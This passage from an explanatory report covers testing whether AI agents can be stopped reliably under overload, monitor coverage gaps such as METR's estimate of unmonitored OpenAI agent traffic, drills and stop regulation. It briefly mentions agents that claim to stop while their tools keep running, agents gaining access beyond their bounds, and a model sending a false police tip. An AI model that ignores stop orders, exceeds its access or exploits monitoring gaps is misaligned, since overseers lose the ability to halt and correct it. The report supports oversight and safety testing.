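| Agents stopped by mistake | Count those outside the chosen group that stopped working |
| Commands that got no answer | Count each one as a failure |

Timing must start when the operator first tries to stop the agents, because they keep running while the operator logs in and while the request waits to reach the stop server. Decoys can help find unmediated paths. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, three US agencies suggest planting "canaries", which reveal when an agent has gained access outside its intended bounds.

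#### Why a quiet average says little

Suppose a stop takes 0.1 seconds under normal load and 84 seconds in the retry storm described earlier, and the system is overloaded 0.1% of the time. Stops tested at random moments would average 0.18 seconds. But runaway agents cause overloads, so operators are much more likely to need a stop during one. If half of all emergency stops happen during an overload, emergency stops would average 42 seconds, more than 200 times the test average.

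The test program can also hide the slowest results. Suppose a tester plans to send one stop command a second for ten minutes, and the system freezes for one of those minutes. Sixty of the 600 commands fall within the freeze, so the 99th-percentile response time is about 54 seconds. If the program waits for each reply before sending the next command, it sends only one command during the freeze. That leaves one slow result among 541, and the 99th percentile looks normal. Performance engineers call this mistake *coordinated omission*. Testers can avoid it by sending commands on schedule, whether or not earlier ones have finished.

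### How many trials a claim needs

A few clean trials can't support a claim about rare failures. If each stop independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

- n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, this gives 2,995 trials. A hundred trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 3%. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total to make the same one-in-a-thousand claim.

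The same calculation applies to percentiles. If 2,995 stops all finish within 30 seconds, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of stops under the same conditions would finish that quickly.

A stop command that fails one time in a thousand may still be too unreliable for a fleet. If an operator tries to stop 2,000 agents and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of not stopping, two will keep running on average, and the chance that every agent stops is 13.5%.

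If each trial takes ten minutes, including recovery, 3,000 trials of one combination take three weeks. Testing all 54 combinations this way would take just over three years on one test system. Spreading 3,000 trials across all the combinations would take only three weeks, but each would get only about 56 trials. The tester could then make the one-in-a-thousand claim for the mixture as a whole, but any single combination might still fail about 5% of the time.

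It makes sense to start with a few trials of every combination, because serious faults show up quickly. A stop that fails half the time has only a 3% chance of passing five trials in a row. The operator can then save the long runs for the combinations that matter most.

The trials also have to be independent. A thousand stops issued during the same overload count for little more than one trial, because whatever lets one through probably lets the others through too. Even many independent trials don't show whether the stop works under conditions the tester didn't think to create.

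### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a simpler test called a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that the agent can no longer access any systems and has stopped all activity. The article argues that agents should get no system access until the organisation is sure they will stop, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

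The drill rightly checks access and activity rather than the agent's reply, since an agent can agree to stop while its harness continues to run tools. The article also recommends that organisations test agents as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what they do together, as in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

As described, the drill has no time limit and doesn't involve overload, so a system could pass it under light load and still fail during a retry storm. Drills are also too infrequent to reveal rare failures. Ten years of monthly drills without a failure would only show that the failure rate is probably below 2.5%.

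Drills can still find faults that a test copy can't, such as an expired certificate on the real system or an engineer who doesn't know the procedure. An operator could saturate a different shared resource in each monthly drill and cover all nine in nine months, but on a live system they would have to do this at a quiet time, with someone ready to cut off the test traffic. Lu points out that a successful check confirms only the conditions it covered, and that operators have to repeat it when the relevant configuration changes. A drill run before the last network change may therefore prove little.

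### What published tests leave out

Several systems described earlier have published results that cover part of the full test.

| System | What its developers published | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Execution Broker | Revocation within 5.2 seconds at the broker | An overloaded revocation service; credentials already issued |
| Control Room | A 35-second maximum | Percentiles; behaviour under load; delay before the order arrives |
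| Khan's gate | Actions that leak past a pause or cancellation; throughput | A gate that shares a saturated network or database |
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | Whether targets accept late actions, in 17 cases | Real service providers; stop latency under load |
| Airlock | Harmful actions after an alert | Agents that evade tracing; an overloaded control path |
| AgentCgroup | Memory shortage with three agent sessions | Any stop command |
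| Cloudflare's emergency access | A drill with more than 200 staff | Time to gain access; failed attempts |

None of these tests issued a stop command while agents were saturating a resource that the command needed.

### Detection, decision and stopping

A fast stop can still come too late. The harm from a runaway agent depends on stop latency and on the two delays before it:

- *detection time*, from the first harmful action to the alert
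- *decision time*, from the alert to the stop command

OpenAI has published targets for parts of both. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring system flags concerning activity. Staff then have the 30 minutes described earlier to rule out a false alarm.

If each of the two steps takes the full 30 minutes and Control Room then takes its maximum of 35 seconds, the agent runs for just over an hour after the monitor detects it. Stop latency makes up about 1% of that time. At €500 a second, the looping refund agent would pay out about €1.8 million, including €17,500 in the last 35 seconds. Any delay in detection would add to the total.

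eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says that staff halt the process immediately if they can't clear the alert in time. OpenAI says only that the teams "are expected to pause" it. A rule for staff is weaker than an automatic stop because someone still has to act.

People can fail to use a working stop even when the danger is obvious. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. An employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

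#### How much a monitor covers

Even with a fast stop, a monitor can't raise an alert about activity it doesn't cover. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and estimated that it could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents whose models were at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. By that estimate, the system could not have raised an alert about roughly 6% to 25% of this traffic.

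OpenAI has given a much smaller figure, with less than 0.1% of traffic from its internal coding agents unmonitored, according to IT Brief UK. The two figures may cover different traffic, so they don't necessarily conflict, but METR's is more useful to an outsider because OpenAI didn't produce it. METR's figure may be out of date, though. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that it describes the system on or before 21 July 2026, and that OpenAI was already expanding the system.

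In August, OpenAI said it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and its more capable models. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored.

#### Is stop latency worth worrying about?

Some of the delays in 2026 were so long that cutting the time a stop takes from 35 minutes to 35 seconds would have made little difference. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that nobody detected a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, but may have detected it earlier. Mitiga has a commercial interest in better detection, but the concern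 about slow detection is sound.

The case for improving detection is less convincing for runaway loops, which are easy to detect because they produce so much traffic. Within about five seconds, a gateway could flag an agent acting at ten times its normal rate, and an automatic rule could order a stop immediately. If the order then waited 84 seconds in the agents' queue, stop latency would account for 94% of the total delay. Improving detection therefore does little for the cases that overload the system unless the stop order also reaches the agents promptly.

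Automatic rules are useful because some failures leave people no time to discuss a response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many services, and that revoking credentials needs more attention.

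Poor detection can also make a stop too broad. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations may shut down a whole system unnecessarily when they can't see how far an incident has spread. Leases and budgets limit harm without an alert, so they help even when nobody notices an incident.

### What the rules require

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the US, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart.

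Perez also had two language models classify reports of AI harm, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. In cases where someone could have stopped the system but didn't, the missing element was mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional authority for economic and informational harms. These results are rough because news reports often omit such details, but they suggest that agents need technical requirements as well as clear authority.

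| Rule | Status | What it asks for | Must the stop work under overload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable | A way to interrupt a high-risk system safely | Not explicitly |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guide, October 2026 | Voluntary | Shutdown policies and working shutdown mechanisms | Apparently not |
| Multi-government agent guidance, May 2026 | Voluntary | Interruption during tasks; fail-safe defaults | No |
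| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US Congress | A technical ability to halt the most powerful systems | Apparently not |
| ISO 13850 | Standard for machinery | An emergency stop that is always available | In effect, yes |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can use a stop button or similar procedure to make them "come to a halt in a safe state". The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

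The article sets no time limit and doesn't mention load. Perez adds that it doesn't specify who may stop the system or what counts as a safe state. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and a regulator might read this to include a stop that works under overload. But many business agents, probably including the refund agent, wouldn't count as high-risk.

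#### The October 2026 guide

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI. The sixth practice is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity, and the seventh is to verify containment before agents resume work.

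The Vanguard USA reports that operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that are down or have been tampered with, and should check that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds drills and mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" agents. Neither account gives a figure for "rapidly" or mentions testing under load.

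The policy on monitor outages comes closest to addressing the problem. If agents overload the monitor, the operator should have a plan for shutting them down, but the same overload may also block the stop command.

The guide doesn't count actions caused by prompt injection as control incidents, because it treats them as instructed by an attacker. Operators should still test the stop on hijacked agents, since these agents can use the same permissions and overload the same servers.

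#### The May 2026 guidance

In *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries come close to asking for a stop that works under overload. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. In one of its scenarios, agents keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until the extra traffic strains the system.

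The guidance recommends that people be able to interrupt agents during a task, that rate limits cut off long-running work, and that agents stop and ask for help when uncertain. It also mentions chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. But it doesn't recommend combining these ideas to test whether an interruption still works while agents are straining the system.

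#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button".

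A developer whose switch works only when the system is lightly loaded could still claim to have the technical ability to halt it. The critics quoted by IT Brew worry instead that shutting down a model could disrupt essential services. They also say that when a model is part of business software, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer should decide to shut it down. One security executive considers a universal switch nearly impossible and advises companies to concentrate on the agents they control. Companies can also test whether a stop works on those agents.

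#### ISO 13850

This international standard for emergency stops on machines requires the stop function to be available and working at all times, and to override all other functions in every operating mode. A machine would fail this requirement if heavy use could block its emergency stop. After a stop, the machine must not restart until someone resets the stop by hand, and the reset alone must not start it.

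ISO 13850 doesn't apply to software agents, and its emergency stop supplements other safeguards. But the standard's main requirement would work well in a law or contract for agents if it came with numbers. For example, a buyer could require that 99.9% of stops finish within 30 seconds while any one shared resource is saturated for five minutes. The supplier would have to show the results of about 3,000 trials without a failure, and an independent tester could repeat some of them.
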